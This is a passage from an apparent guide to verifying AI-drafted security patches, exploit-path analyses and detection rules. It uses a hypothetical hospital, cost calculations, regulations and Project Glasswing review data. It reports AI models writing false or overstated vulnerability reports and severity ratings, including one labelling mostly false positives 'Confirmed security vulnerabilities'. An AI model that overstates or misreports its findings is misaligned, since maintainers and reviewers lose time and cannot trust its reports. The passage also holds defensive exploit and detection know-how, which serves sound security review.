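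Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has warned organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" as AI uncovers hidden flaws, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. The NCSC advises them to update by default, with exceptions for safety-critical systems, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*. In 2024 guidance summarised by The Stack, the NCSC suggested installing updates within five days for internet-facing services and within a week for operating systems and applications, and reminded organisations to test updates on their own systems.

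These deadlines are mostly meant for patches that a supplier has already written and tested. A team with an AI-drafted patch for its own code has to fit all the testing into the same few days. Under the *Vulnerability management policy*, the UK Department for Education's developers must mitigate a critical problem within 24 hours but have 14 days to remediate it, which leaves time to check the permanent repair.

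### What a two-day check costs

Suppose the hospital's converter patch has a 20% chance of doing harm, for example by rejecting genuine letters, and that a harmful patch costs 200,000 to put right. A two-day check would lower the chance to 5%. A successful attack would cost 2 million. The check saves 15% of 200,000, or 30,000. The delay costs two days of exposure:

- At a 1% daily chance of attack, 2 × 1% × 2,000,000 = 40,000, so the check costs more than it saves.
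- At 0.2%, 2 × 0.2% × 2,000,000 = 8,000, so the check is worth doing.

The benefit of checking equals the expected loss from delay when the daily chance of an attack is 0.75%. In general, this break-even chance is the reduction in the risk of harm times the cost of harm, divided by the product of the days of delay and the cost of an attack.

Even at a 1% daily chance of attack, the hospital can do part of the check before releasing the patch. Most checks find the obvious problems early. Suppose the first half-day lowers the chance of harm from 20% to 9%, and the remaining day and a half lowers it to 5%. The first half-day then saves 22,000 and costs 10,000, while the rest saves only 8,000 and costs 30,000. The hospital should therefore run the quick tests, release the patch and finish the review afterwards.

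A temporary mitigation changes the calculation again. Suppose a firewall rule that rejects malformed letters stops 90% of attacks, and costs 3,000 a day because staff have to handle some genuine letters by hand. The expected total cost of each choice is then:

| Choice | 1% daily chance of attack | 0.2% daily chance of attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| Release at once | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Half-day check, then release | 28,000 | 20,000 |
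| Two-day check, no mitigation | 50,000 | 18,000 |
| Two-day check behind the mitigation | 20,000 | 16,800 |

At the higher risk, the mitigation makes the full check the best choice instead of the worst. At the lower risk it saves only 1,200, and if it cost 4,000 a day the hospital would do better without it. Akamai, which sells this kind of filtering as "virtual patching", also describes using a filter to block attacks on the flaw while developers build and test the repair. But a filter is also a change to production, so if a model wrote the firewall rule, someone has to test it against both the proof of concept and ordinary letters before relying on it. Switching off uploads is cruder but needs much less checking.

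The calculation leaves out a good deal. It treats the daily chance of attack as constant, although the chance can jump when someone publishes the flaw. It assumes that every released patch stops the attack, whereas a patch that misses the root cause leaves the hospital exposed and possibly less watchful. Reviewers work for nothing in this example. A harmful patch costs the same whether the team notices it after an hour or a month, though a staged release would limit the damage. And the sums compare averages, which may not suit a hospital that could not survive a 2 million loss. (Adding the daily chances together also slightly overstates the risk, but over two days the difference is only 200.)

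The attack probability is the hardest number to find. For flaws with a CVE number, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that someone will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days, and updates the estimate daily. A 1% chance per day corresponds to about 26% over 30 days, and 0.2% per day to about 6%. EPSS counts attacks on anyone, so the chance for one hospital is usually lower. The converter flaw has no CVE number and therefore no EPSS score.

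In VulnCheck's breakdown, 379 flaws had no known exploitation by the day of publication. Attackers exploited 75 of them within the next month, or roughly 0.7% a day. All 379 were eventually exploited, and the first victim could have been anywhere, so a 1% daily chance is high for one particular hospital. That figure would suit a flaw that attackers are already using widely against exposed systems. A team that assumes 1% for every finding will skip worthwhile checks.

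The same arithmetic gives a very different result for dismissals, because the exposure has no planned end. If the model wrongly dismisses the converter flaw and nobody notices for 90 days, even a 0.2% daily chance of attack adds up to 16%, for an expected loss of about 330,000. If one such dismissal in a hundred is wrong, a second look at each is worth up to 3,300. For internet-facing systems that hold patient records, that easily covers a few hours of an engineer's time.

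### What existing rules require

Most rules on changing software predate AI-drafted patches and make no exception for them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies must use and many other organisations adopt. Three of its controls apply directly:

- Change control (CM-3): the organisation decides which kinds of change need formal approval, reviews each one with its security impact in mind, and keeps a record of the decision. An enhancement to this control adds testing and validation before the change is final.
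- Impact analysis (CM-4): someone analyses the possible effects on security and privacy before the change goes in. For systems in NIST's high-impact category, this includes analysis in a separate test environment.
- Flaw remediation (SI-2): the organisation tests security updates for effectiveness and side effects before installing them, and installs them within a period that it sets for itself.

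NIST bases these duties on how much damage a system failure could do. Its baseline for low-impact systems includes impact analysis and flaw remediation but not formal change control, which starts with moderate-impact systems. In its notes on flaw remediation, NIST also accepts that testing may be unnecessary or impractical for simple malware-signature updates. This exception suits a rule that only alerts. After the CrowdStrike failure, a team should hesitate to extend it to rules that run deep inside the operating system or block activity on thousands of machines.

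For federal agencies, CISA's directive now sets the patching deadline that SI-2 left open, but they must still test patches. An agency with three days to patch has to finish testing within those three days or ask CISA about an exception. NIST's guide to patch management, SP 800-40, advises organisations to plan for routine patching, emergency patching, emergency mitigation when no patch is ready, and systems that can't be patched. For example, a hospital that has already decided who may switch off uploads can do it faster when it has to.

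From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of software and connected products to fix vulnerabilities without delay, test their products' security regularly, and distribute security updates, free of charge in most cases. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report an actively exploited vulnerability within 24 hours of learning of it, send a fuller notification within 72 hours, and deliver a final report within 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available. The 24-hour limit applies only to the warning, so it gives no reason to skip tests on the patch. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must also tell whoever maintains the component and share any fix it has developed. If a model drafted that fix, the manufacturer's validation affects everyone who uses the component.

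The hospital's converter falls outside the Act as long as the hospital uses it only for its own service and does not supply it to others. Devices covered by the EU's medical device regulations are also exempt, because those regulations set separate safety requirements.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk AI systems. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it, and they must stay aware of automation bias. Annex III classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Under Recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components, so this category does not cover AI cyber models intended solely for that purpose.

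A tool that only drafts detection rules, patches and exploit paths is therefore unlikely to fall under Article 14, even at a power company. However, the exclusion appears in a recital, which guides interpretation of the law but is not binding. It is also limited by the word "solely", so an operator could not rely on it if the same AI system also decided when to shut down a turbine. AI inside a medical device can also be high-risk on other grounds. A security team can still adopt Article 14's requirements voluntarily, and Bono's phishing experiment is a good reason to take the requirement on automation bias seriously.

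Government advice is stricter for operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as turbines and valves. In December 2025 agencies from seven countries, led by CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They say that the plant's owner is responsible for safety whatever the AI recommends, that people should stay involved in decisions, and that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions. They also recommend sending data out of the plant's network to the AI system instead of giving that system permanent access to the network. Using a model to draft a patch on an office computer is easily compatible with this advice, but letting a model change a controller's settings is not.

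### A web company, a hospital and a power plant

The same draft needs different amounts of checking in different organisations, mainly because a bad change costs them different amounts. Assume again that a two-day check cuts the chance of harm from 20% to 5%, and take these invented costs:

| System | Harmful patch | Successful attack | Break-even daily chance of attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Web company's shop | 20,000 | 2 million | 0.075% |
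| Hospital's upload service | 200,000 | 2 million | 0.75% |
| Power plant's control system | 10 million | 20 million | 3.75% |

The web company can restore the previous version of its shop in minutes, so a bad patch does little harm and a two-day check is seldom worth the delay. It should rely on fast automatic tests and one attentive reviewer. It still needs the slower check for changes it cannot reverse, such as a patch that rewrites customers' stored data, and for changes to its login system, where a mistake could expose every account at once.

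The hospital's upload service resembles the web shop, except that a lost letter can delay someone's treatment. According to Security Magazine, CISA's earlier method for ranking vulnerabilities considered a flaw's effects on public well-being and on the organisation's mission, but the four facts in the new directive cover neither. A hospital that borrows the directive's deadlines should therefore also ask how a flaw could affect patients.

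For medical devices, the hospital should not use the cost calculation, because it would weigh a patient's injury against the cost of a data breach. The hospital usually cannot install its own patch anyway, because the manufacturer has to show that the device remains safe after the change. US law requires makers of connected devices to supply patches on a regular cycle, and sooner when a critical flaw creates uncontrolled risk. An AI-drafted patch for an infusion pump is best sent to the manufacturer as evidence of the flaw. Meanwhile, the hospital can isolate the pump on its own network segment once clinical staff confirm that it will still receive the data it needs.

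At a power plant, even a correct patch may require a restart, and the next planned shutdown could be months away. North American reliability rules allow for this by requiring operators of the more important control systems to assess new security patches at least every 35 days, then giving them another 35 days to install each applicable patch or write a dated plan for mitigating the flaw. While the control system is isolated, the daily chance of attack is likely to stay well below the table's break-even figure of 3.75%. If attackers were already exploiting the flaw and could reach the system from the internet, the chance could exceed that figure, and the operator would have to disconnect the system during testing.

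### The sorting table

A draft belongs at the highest level for which it meets any condition. The hospital's shell rule starts at level 1 and moves to level 3 if it gains the ability to block. Accepting the model's exploit path is a level 1 decision because the worst result is some wasted work, but dismissing it would be level 3. The converter patch is at level 3 because patients depend on the service. At every level, a named person makes the final decision, not the model that wrote the draft.

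| Level | Typical drafts | Checks before production | If an attack may come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An error wastes staff time | Rules that only alert; findings accepted for investigation | One person compares the draft with its evidence and tries any rule on past telemetry | Release now and finish the check within a day |
| 2. An error breaks one minor system that the team can quickly restore | Patches to internal tools; dismissed findings on isolated systems | Level 1, plus tests of the flaw and of existing functions where code changes, a reviewer who knows the system, and a tested way to undo the change | Run the quick tests, release, and complete the review afterwards |
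| 3. An error interrupts an important service, spreads to many systems or leaves an exposed flaw open | Patches to public services; blocking rules; dismissed findings on internet-facing systems | Level 2, plus a separate test environment for changes, a second independent reviewer, a written impact analysis, the service owner's approval and a staged release | Apply a temporary mitigation; if none works, the service owner records which checks to postpone and why |
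| 4. An error could injure someone or cause damage that nobody can undo | Changes to medical devices or plant controls; irreversible changes to data | Level 3, plus approval from the manufacturer or the responsible safety engineer, tests on equivalent equipment, and installation during planned downtime | Isolate the system where that is safe, and complete every check |

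## Checking an exploit-path analysis

An exploit path fails if any step is false, so a reviewer has to check each step separately. A language model can explain a wrong conclusion as fluently as a right one, so reading the analysis is not enough. Stephen Sims, who teaches security testing at the SANS Institute, treats such output as a lead until someone has tested it. He warns in *AI Can Find Bugs, But Human Knowledge Still Proves Them* that a polished report with a severity rating and a reasonable-looking proof of concept may describe a bug that does not exist in the deployed system.

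### Five claims and who can settle them

The hospital's exploit path runs from an uploaded letter to the patient records. The analysis contains five claims, and no one at the hospital can verify all of them alone.

| Claim | Question at the hospital | Evidence that settles it | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw exists | Does the converter copy more bytes than fit? | Source code of the version in use; a crash in an isolated copy | The converter's developers |
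| Input can reach it | Does an uploaded letter arrive at that function with its false length intact? | The code between the upload page and the converter; a test letter sent through a copy of the service | The appointment service's developers |
| The preconditions hold here | Can the converter's account read the database password? Does the database accept logins from that machine? | Live configuration, file permissions, firewall rules, the database's list of accounts | System, network and database administrators |
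| Existing defences do not stop it | Does anything reject the letter, confine the converter or block the login? | The settings of each defence; a test with the defence switched on | The security team |
| The end point matters | What can this database account read or change? | The account's permissions and the contents of the tables | The database administrator and the manager responsible for patient records |

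An attacker may be unable to reach a real flaw because it sits in a library function that the program never calls, or in a feature that the hospital has switched off. Sims lists the questions a tester has to answer about reachability, including whether the attacker must log in first, whether the production configuration exposes the code, and whether the application cleans or rejects the input before it does damage.

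The third claim is the hardest for a model to judge from source code because it depends on the live environment. It is also easy to get wrong by checking the wrong records. If the network logs show no connection from the converter's machine to the database, a connection may still be possible. A firewall rule that forbids the connection, or a test login that the database refuses, is much better evidence.

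Existing defences can make a flaw less serious than first reported. An advisory in the GCVE vulnerability database describes a flaw in Hono, a JavaScript web framework, which did not properly check cookie names. This reportedly let an attacker insert extra headers into a server's response. Testers could not reproduce the injection because, in the environments they tried, the malformed header was rejected before the server sent it. The developers still released a fix, since the bad names caused errors and other environments might behave differently.

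The end point needs checking because reports tend to describe the worst case. Sims gives the example of a server that an attacker can make fetch a web address, which matters only if the attacker can use it to get to something they couldn't otherwise reach. At the hospital, a path ending at an account that can read every patient's record is much more serious than one ending at an account that can read only clinic opening hours.

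An exploit path fails if any claim it depends on is false, so it makes sense to start with checks that are quick and might well refute it. Suppose the database check takes half an hour, a full reproduction takes 16 hours, and each has a 10% chance of refuting the path. Starting with the database check takes 14.9 hours on average (0.5 + 0.9 × 16), while starting with the reproduction takes 16.45 hours (16 + 0.9 × 0.5).

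An exploit path that fails at one step can still contain a flaw that needs fixing. Even if the database refuses logins from the converter's machine, an attacker who controls the converter can still read every letter that passes through it. The reviewer should therefore reject the false step and assess the rest instead of closing the whole finding.

### Reproducing the path in an isolated copy

To reproduce the path, the hospital builds a copy of the upload service, the converter and the database on machines with no connection to production. It fills the database with invented patients and runs the model's proof of concept there. The isolation protects the live service from the test and from the proof of concept itself, which nobody has checked yet.

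The copy must have the same converter version, build settings, account permissions, filters and firewall rules as production wherever the path depends on them. An attack that works on a developer's laptop with the protections switched off may fail against the real service.

Before the test, the reviewer should write down what result would count as success. Sims points out that a crash may let an attacker run their own code, may only interrupt the service, or may be a reliability fault with no security effect. If a malformed letter sent through the upload page crashes the converter, the hospital has good evidence for the first two claims but none about the database password.

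Some proofs of concept appear to work without showing that the attack would. One that calls the converter's function directly skips the upload page, so it cannot show that an attacker's letter would reach the converter. Another might print a success message regardless of the result. The hospital can catch most of these with two control runs. An ordinary letter should convert normally, and the malformed letter should have no effect on a copy of the converter in which a developer has fixed the flaw.

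### False paths and false reassurance

An analysis that wrongly calls a flaw "not exploitable" leaves the flaw open, whereas a false exploit path mainly wastes work. Bono's phishing trial suggested that people are also worse at catching false reassurance than false alarms.

The two conclusions also need different evidence. "This path works" concerns a single route, so one successful reproduction proves it for the copy, and for production as far as the copy matches. "Not exploitable" covers every route and every attacker, including attackers more skilled than the tester, but a failed reproduction shows only that one person's attempts did not work on one copy in the time available. The tester may have made a small mistake in the input, or the copy may have lacked a setting that production has.

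A sound dismissal therefore rests on a fact that blocks every route, such as a build that leaves out the vulnerable function. Suppose the model dismisses the converter flaw because the upload page checks each letter's length. Even if it does, letters also reach the converter through nightly transfers from family doctors, e-mails to the referrals office and the scanner at reception, all of which bypass the upload page. The dismissal should include the blocking fact, the evidence for it, the person who confirmed it and the changes that would reopen the finding, such as a new way of sending letters.

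A short list of findings is also weak reassurance. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program used on many devices. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (May 2026), he reported that a scan with Anthropic's Claude Mythos had found one vulnerability. By October, according to the blog page *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, he had 22 vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, and one was serious enough to bring the release forward. Some of the 22 may be in code written after the scan, but the single finding in May was clearly poor evidence that little else remained.

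### How probabilities combine

Suppose a reviewer reads the hospital's path and judges each of the five claims 90% likely to be true. If the claims are independent, the chance that the whole path works is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The reviewer should therefore expect about four in ten such paths to fail, even when every step seems convincing. If the hospital confirms three of the claims directly, only two remain uncertain, and the chance rises to 0.9², or 81%.

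Letters reach the converter by four routes: the upload page, the nightly transfers, e-mail and the scanner. A model that finds each route with 80% probability finds all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Although it finds 3.2 routes on average, in 59% of cases at least one stays open after the hospital has blocked every route the model listed. This is a strong reason to repair the converter instead of filtering the routes one by one.

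Both results assume that the errors are independent, which is rarely exactly true. The next table keeps the 90% and 80% figures but changes how the errors relate to each other.

| | Errors independent | Errors always occur together | Errors never occur together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All five claims true | 59% | 90% | 50% |
| All four routes found | 41% | 80% | 20% |
| No route found | 0.16% | 20% | 0% |

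Errors occur together when they have a common cause. If the model took all five claims from the same network diagram, they may all be right, or all be wrong because the diagram is out of date. The chance that the path holds is then above 59%, and the reviewer learns more from checking the diagram once than from rereading each step. A common cause of missed routes makes a complete list more likely, but it also raises the chance of finding no routes from about one in 600 to one in five.

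This also determines whether a second run of the model helps. If the second run misses routes independently of the first, the two together have a 96% chance of finding each route and an 85% chance of finding all four. If both runs miss the nightly transfers because the transfer settings are not in the repository, the second adds nothing. A network administrator who knows where the letters come from would probably help more, because that person would miss different things than the model does.

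The steps of a path partly depend on each other, so a reviewer should ask how likely each step is if the earlier ones are true. If the converter's account can read the database password, someone probably put it there for a working connection, so the chance that the database accepts the login might be 99% instead of 90%. With the other four claims at 90%, the chance that all five are true is 65%.

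At the hospital, a tester sends a malformed letter through the copy of the upload page, and the converter crashes. The upload filter checks only the file type. The administrators confirm that the converter's account can read the password, that the database accepts the password from that machine, and that it gives access to every patient's record. But after a day's work, the tester has not been able to use the crash to take control of the converter.

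The path is therefore unproven at one step. The security lead accepts the finding anyway, because a crash alone would stop referral letters and a day of failed attempts does not show that control is impossible. The administrators also find that the converter does not need the password, and plan to remove the password from the machine. That would break the path even if an attacker can take over the converter.

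### How many findings survive human review

The largest published record of people checking a model's findings comes from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026. The project gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview to scan their own software. Anthropic also used the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects and had six outside security firms review the results. Reviewers reproduce each issue and reassess its severity. If they confirm it, they look for an existing fix and write a report for the maintainer.

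Anthropic published two different sets of totals on 22 May, one in *Project Glasswing* (2026) and one on its disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). By 2 November, it had raised the dashboard counts considerably.

| | Project update, 22 May | Dashboard, 22 May | Dashboard, 2 November |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Severities in the rows below "Candidates" | High and critical | All | All |
| Candidates | 23,019, of which the model rated 6,202 high or critical | 23,019 | 37,966 |
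| Reviewed by people | 1,752 | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (90.6%) | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Still high or critical after review | 1,094 (62.4%) | Not given | Not given on this basis |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 75 | 97 | 629 |

The figure of "more than ten thousand" serious vulnerabilities, repeated in Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), is separate from all of these. It covers what the partner organisations found in their own software, and Anthropic has not said how many of those findings people confirmed.

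Aspen Digital (2026), the Aspen Institute's technology policy programme, wrongly describes 1,587 findings as confirmed high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities. Reviewers confirmed 1,094 at those levels and judged the other 493 to be real but less serious. The word "disclosed" can also mislead. Coopersmith (2026) told an open-source security mailing list, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, that Anthropic uses it for findings reported to maintainers, not for findings made public.

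The percentages apply only to findings that somebody reviewed. The outside firms had reviewed 8% of all candidates by May and 17% by November, but the number they had not reviewed grew by half over the same period, from 21,119 to 31,590. Anthropic estimated in May that the 6,202 findings would yield nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities, which assumes that the unreviewed findings are as likely to be serious vulnerabilities as the reviewed ones. As of November, 3,225 of the 5,087 findings reported to maintainers had not been reviewed by an outside firm, and Anthropic warns that these may include false positives.

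Even a confirmed finding may not give an attacker a way in. Anthropic counts any real bug as a true positive, even if others had already reported it or attackers cannot usually reach the code. The 94.2% therefore mostly measures the first of the five claims. An organisation that runs the affected software still has to check the other four itself.

### Disputes over severity and withdrawn findings

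Reviewers changed the model's severity ratings more often than its verdicts on whether a bug was real. In May, they kept only 62.4% of its high and critical findings in those two categories. The November dashboard covers 1,430 findings that Claude rated high or critical, and the outside firms gave 1,373 of them (96%) one of the same two ratings. The higher figure may overstate any improvement because it includes only findings in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists what the company has reported or plans to report. Anthropic gives priority to serious findings when it reports, so many that the firms downgraded may never have entered the ledger.

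The agreement is also weaker for critical ratings. The firms kept only 170 of Claude's 302 (56%). Anthropic says the firms tend to rate findings lower because they consider each project's own rules, which Claude does not have when it assesses a finding.

VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity found a larger gap when he compared Claude with the maintainers. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted the ledger nearly five months into the project. Among findings with both ratings, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical and maintainers only 51.3%. Anthropic then claimed 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 were in the ledger:

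| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---:|
| Reported to the maintainer, no confirmed fix | 2,096 |
| Withdrawn | 245 |
| Fixed | 202 |
| Not yet reported | 191 |
| Duplicate | 2 |

Garrity doubted Anthropic's claim at the time that 91.4% of reviewed findings were real, because withdrawn and duplicate findings outnumbered fixed ones. This inference depends on what "withdrawn" means. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) applies the word to any ledger entry that is no longer active. Anthropic may have retracted the finding, discovered that it duplicated a known issue, or edited its details, which creates a new entry for the same bug. The 245 therefore include an unknown number of real vulnerabilities.

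Even if all 245 were mistakes, they would make up 9% of the ledger, close to the error rate that Anthropic had already admitted for its reviewed findings. The number of fixed findings doesn't show how many were wrong either, because it depends on how fast maintainers work. Garrity's criticism of the records is stronger. The dashboard listed 421 findings as patched, while the ledger listed 202 as fixed. Anthropic withholds details until a finding's disclosure period ends, which may explain part of the difference. Garrity also found 18 bugs that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them.

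There later turned out to be many more than two duplicates. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals, including the number reported to maintainers, after finding that many of its reports described the same bugs as others. Reviewers can overcount flaws even if they confirm every finding correctly.

### The objection that nobody can check the data

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, objected to the project's first results in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 8 June 2026). He welcomed the discovery of vulnerabilities but thought it odd that almost none had a patch. "There's something fishy about the data that I don't understand," he wrote, and he called it a big problem that Anthropic would not release the details.

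In April, he and David Lie had made a more specific case in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), an essay on Schneier on Security. They argued that Anthropic had published the model's successes but not how often it flagged sound code before anyone filtered its output. They cited research on similar models, in which an AI that detected nearly every real bug also reported plausible vulnerabilities in already patched code.

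In its May update, before Schneier's June post, Anthropic argued against publishing its partners' findings in full because doing so would put users at risk until patches were widely installed. It also gave reasons for the small number of patches: most reports were still within the usual 90-day period, some maintainers fix bugs without announcing it, and many are overloaded (some had asked Anthropic to slow down).

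The ledger partly answers the objection. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full details that changes if anyone alters them. When the details are released, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that Anthropic has not rewritten the finding. A matching hash does not prove that the finding was correct, however. The ledger also leaves out thousands of candidates, so outsiders still do not know the false-alarm rate of the model's raw output.

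Schneier's own position has a similar weakness. In the same post, he rejected the common belief that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. A reader, Chris Drake, commented that Schneier could not make that claim without the data he was complaining about.

Schneier and Lie's other argument may matter more for the hospital. They expect models to do best on software that resembles their training data, such as browsers and popular open-source projects, and worse on medical devices and custom-built systems. The hospital's developers maintain their own converter, while the Glasswing percentages come from open-source code. The hospital should therefore track the share of findings its own reviewers confirm, and expect it to differ from the Glasswing percentages.

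### What false reports cost maintainers

Curl's developers have dealt with false AI-written reports for years. The project began paying rewards for vulnerability reports in 2019, and by July 2025 it had paid over $90,000 for 81 genuine problems. By then, Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), about 20% of the year's submissions were what he called AI slop, and only about 5% of all submissions had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities.

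Hackaday's *the curl project drops bug bounties due to ai slop* (2026) describes a collection of false reports that Stenberg published. Many looked alarming, with intimidating vulnerabilities and apparently clear exploits, but examination by a knowledgeable developer showed that none was a real vulnerability. A model had produced each report in seconds, while a person needed much longer to work out what was wrong with it. Curl stopped paying rewards from February 2026. LWN's *Stenberg: The end of the curl bug-bounty program* quotes the announcement, in which Stenberg complained of the "serious mental toll" of dealing with the submissions. Other projects have had the same trouble, and Sims notes that the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd changed its policy on AI-generated reports because they looked polished but mostly added work.

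Quality then improved quickly. By April, Stenberg no longer considered slop a problem, although almost every report now involved AI (*High-Quality Chaos*, 2026). The share of confirmed vulnerabilities had risen to 15–16%, and many more of the rest described other real bugs. But curl was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025. If that means four a week instead of two, the number that did not describe a vulnerability rose from about 1.9 a week to 3.4, so the developers may have had more to sort through.

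The Mythos scan of curl shows that the strongest models need checking too. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, the model's report listed five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities", a label Stenberg found a little amusing coming from the AI itself. Garrity writes that three of the five were false positives, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability. This 20% confirmation rate is far below the rate in Anthropic's reviewed findings, though five findings are too few to support a general rate.

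If the hospital's model flags a possible flaw in an open-source library that the converter uses, the hospital should reproduce the flaw before reporting it to the maintainers. Its report should give the version tested, the steps taken and the effect observed, and mark any claim about further damage as untested.

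## Checking a detection rule

A reviewer can run a detection rule before trusting it, so much of the checking is mechanical. The order of the checks matters because a rule that never fires raises no false alarms, so a broken rule can look perfect in a test on past telemetry. The hospital's team runs eight checks on its shell rule: syntax, field names, the intended attack, variants of that attack, past telemetry, overlap with existing rules, resource use and exclusions. One person can do all eight for a rule that only alerts.

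### Syntax and field names

A monitoring product cannot load a rule with a missing bracket or a badly indented line. Software finds such errors in seconds, and a model can usually correct them from the error message. *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (Bertiger, Filar and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that rewrites its rule until a syntax checker accepts it. Of the 11 rules with reported results, three passed on the first attempt, six on the second and two on the third. The hospital checks the syntax twice, first in the Sigma text and then in the query that a translation program makes from it.

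A wrong field name is more dangerous because it often causes no error. The hospital's draft uses `ParentImage` for the path of the program that started the shell. Suppose the hospital's logs use `parent_path` instead, and the translation program does not convert the name. In many products the query will run and return nothing, as it would if there were no matching events. The reviewer can catch the mistake by searching for events known to occur. The nightly maintenance job starts a shell from the converter, so a search for shells with the converter as parent should return events every night. If it returns none, either the field name is wrong or the converter's machine is not sending its process events to the monitoring system.

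Missing logs may be a common cause of failure. Help Net Security's *Realm Security adds Detection Integrity and Data Haven Search* (2026) repeats a claim that gaps in log collection cause half of all detection rule failures. The number is doubtful because it comes from a vendor's announcement and rests on an unnamed "industry analysis". Still, the failure is easy to cause. A team that drops a field to reduce the high cost of storing telemetry can disable a rule that worked the day before. The hospital should therefore repeat the search whenever someone changes what data it collects.

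### The attack and its variants

The team then stages the attack in the isolated copy it built to check the exploit path. Its tester never managed to take control of the converter, so the team simulates the next step with a test version of the converter that starts a shell on command. The events should reach the query through the same collectors as in production. Pasting a sample event straight into the query tool would skip every point at which an event could get lost or change format.

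*Validating detection rules against live malware with AI* (Botelho, 2026) gives an example of what this test can find. Botelho, who works for the security monitoring vendor LimaCharlie, had Claude examine a piece of Windows malware without running it and write eight detection rules based on what it found. Claude then set up a Windows machine in Microsoft's cloud and ran the malware there. Four of the eight rules did not fire. Claude investigated and changed the rules, and then all eight fired. The cloud machine cost about $0.36, not counting Botelho's Claude subscription, so cost is no reason to skip this test.

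This was a vendor's demonstration with a single piece of malware. Claude corrected the rules against the same malware it used in the second run, so the result of eight out of eight shows only that the rules match that sample. Botelho ran the exercise several times with the same sample and prompts and got different output each time. A team therefore has to test the exact rule it will deploy, because an earlier good result may have come from a different rule.

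Attackers vary their methods, so the hospital's team stages ten versions of the attack. In eight of them the tester opens the common shell `bash`, and the rule fires. In the ninth the tester runs `sh`, which the draft also lists, but the rule does not fire. The server runs Debian Linux, where `/bin/sh` is normally a link to a program named `dash`, and the hospital's logs record the program that actually ran. The reviewer adds `/dash` to the rule, which now catches nine of the ten.

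In the tenth version, the tester reads the database password from inside the converter without starting any other program, so no change to a rule about shells can catch it. The team needs another rule. For example, it could alert on any database login from the converter's machine, since the converter never has to log in to the database.

Catching nine of the ten versions gives only a rough estimate of recall. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to almost 100%, and it assumes that the ten versions were a random sample of real attacks. They were not, because the team could stage only attacks it had thought of.

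A reviewer can also look for fragile conditions by asking whether an attacker could change each one and still carry out the attack. Bertiger and colleagues print two rules for detecting the same e-mail attack, in which an attached message carries an image file with hidden code. The AI-written rule fires only if the recipient's address appears inside the attachment. That was presumably true of the one e-mail the AI had seen, but an attacker could easily leave the address out. The printed part of the human-written rule doesn't require the address, and it covers more file types and a longer list of suspicious code.

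Bertiger and colleagues also score fragility automatically, from 0 to 100, where higher means more fragile. Exact matches on things an attacker can easily replace, such as internet addresses and file hashes, raise the score, and conditions on behaviour lower it. The 11 AI rules average 69.1 and the corresponding human rules 68.8. But the score is based only on the text of a rule, and the two sets found very different numbers of attacks despite their similar averages. The researchers plan to add tests on automatically altered versions of each attack, which would be better evidence.

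### Why rare attacks make false alarms expensive

To catch more variants, the reviewer could widen the rule to alert whenever any program on the hospital's servers starts a shell. Suppose the wider rule wrongly flags one benign event in 100,000. With 40 million events a day, it would raise 400 false alerts daily. If the day also includes two real attack events and the rule's recall is 90%, the rule would raise 1.8 true alerts on average. Precision would be 1.8 divided by 401.8, or about 0.45%. An analyst who spent five minutes on each alert would need more than 33 hours to review one day's alerts.

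| Benign events wrongly flagged | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100,000 | 400 | 1.8 | 0.45% |
| 1 in 1 million | 40 | 1.8 | 4.3% |
| 1 in 10 million | 4 | 1.8 | 31% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.4 | 1.8 | 82% |

Even if the wider rule caught both attack events every day, its precision would rise only to 0.50%. To reach 50% precision with its recall unchanged, it would have to flag no more than about one benign event in 22 million.

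Precision also depends on how many attacks the testers stage. The hospital's original draft had a precision of 20% on a day with ten mock attacks and 32 false alerts. With two attack events a day, 90% recall and the same 32 false alerts, precision would be about 5%. A vendor who tests a rule on data full of attacks will therefore report higher precision than customers will get. False alerts per day is a more useful figure because it doesn't depend on the number of attacks in the test.

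### Replaying past telemetry

The most reliable way to count false alerts is to run the rule on telemetry the hospital already has. The team replays the corrected shell rule on the past 30 days and gets 960 alerts. Grouping them by account and command shows that they all come from the maintenance job, which starts 32 shells a night. The reviewer has to look at the groups before dismissing them, because a match in old telemetry could also be an intruder nobody noticed at the time.

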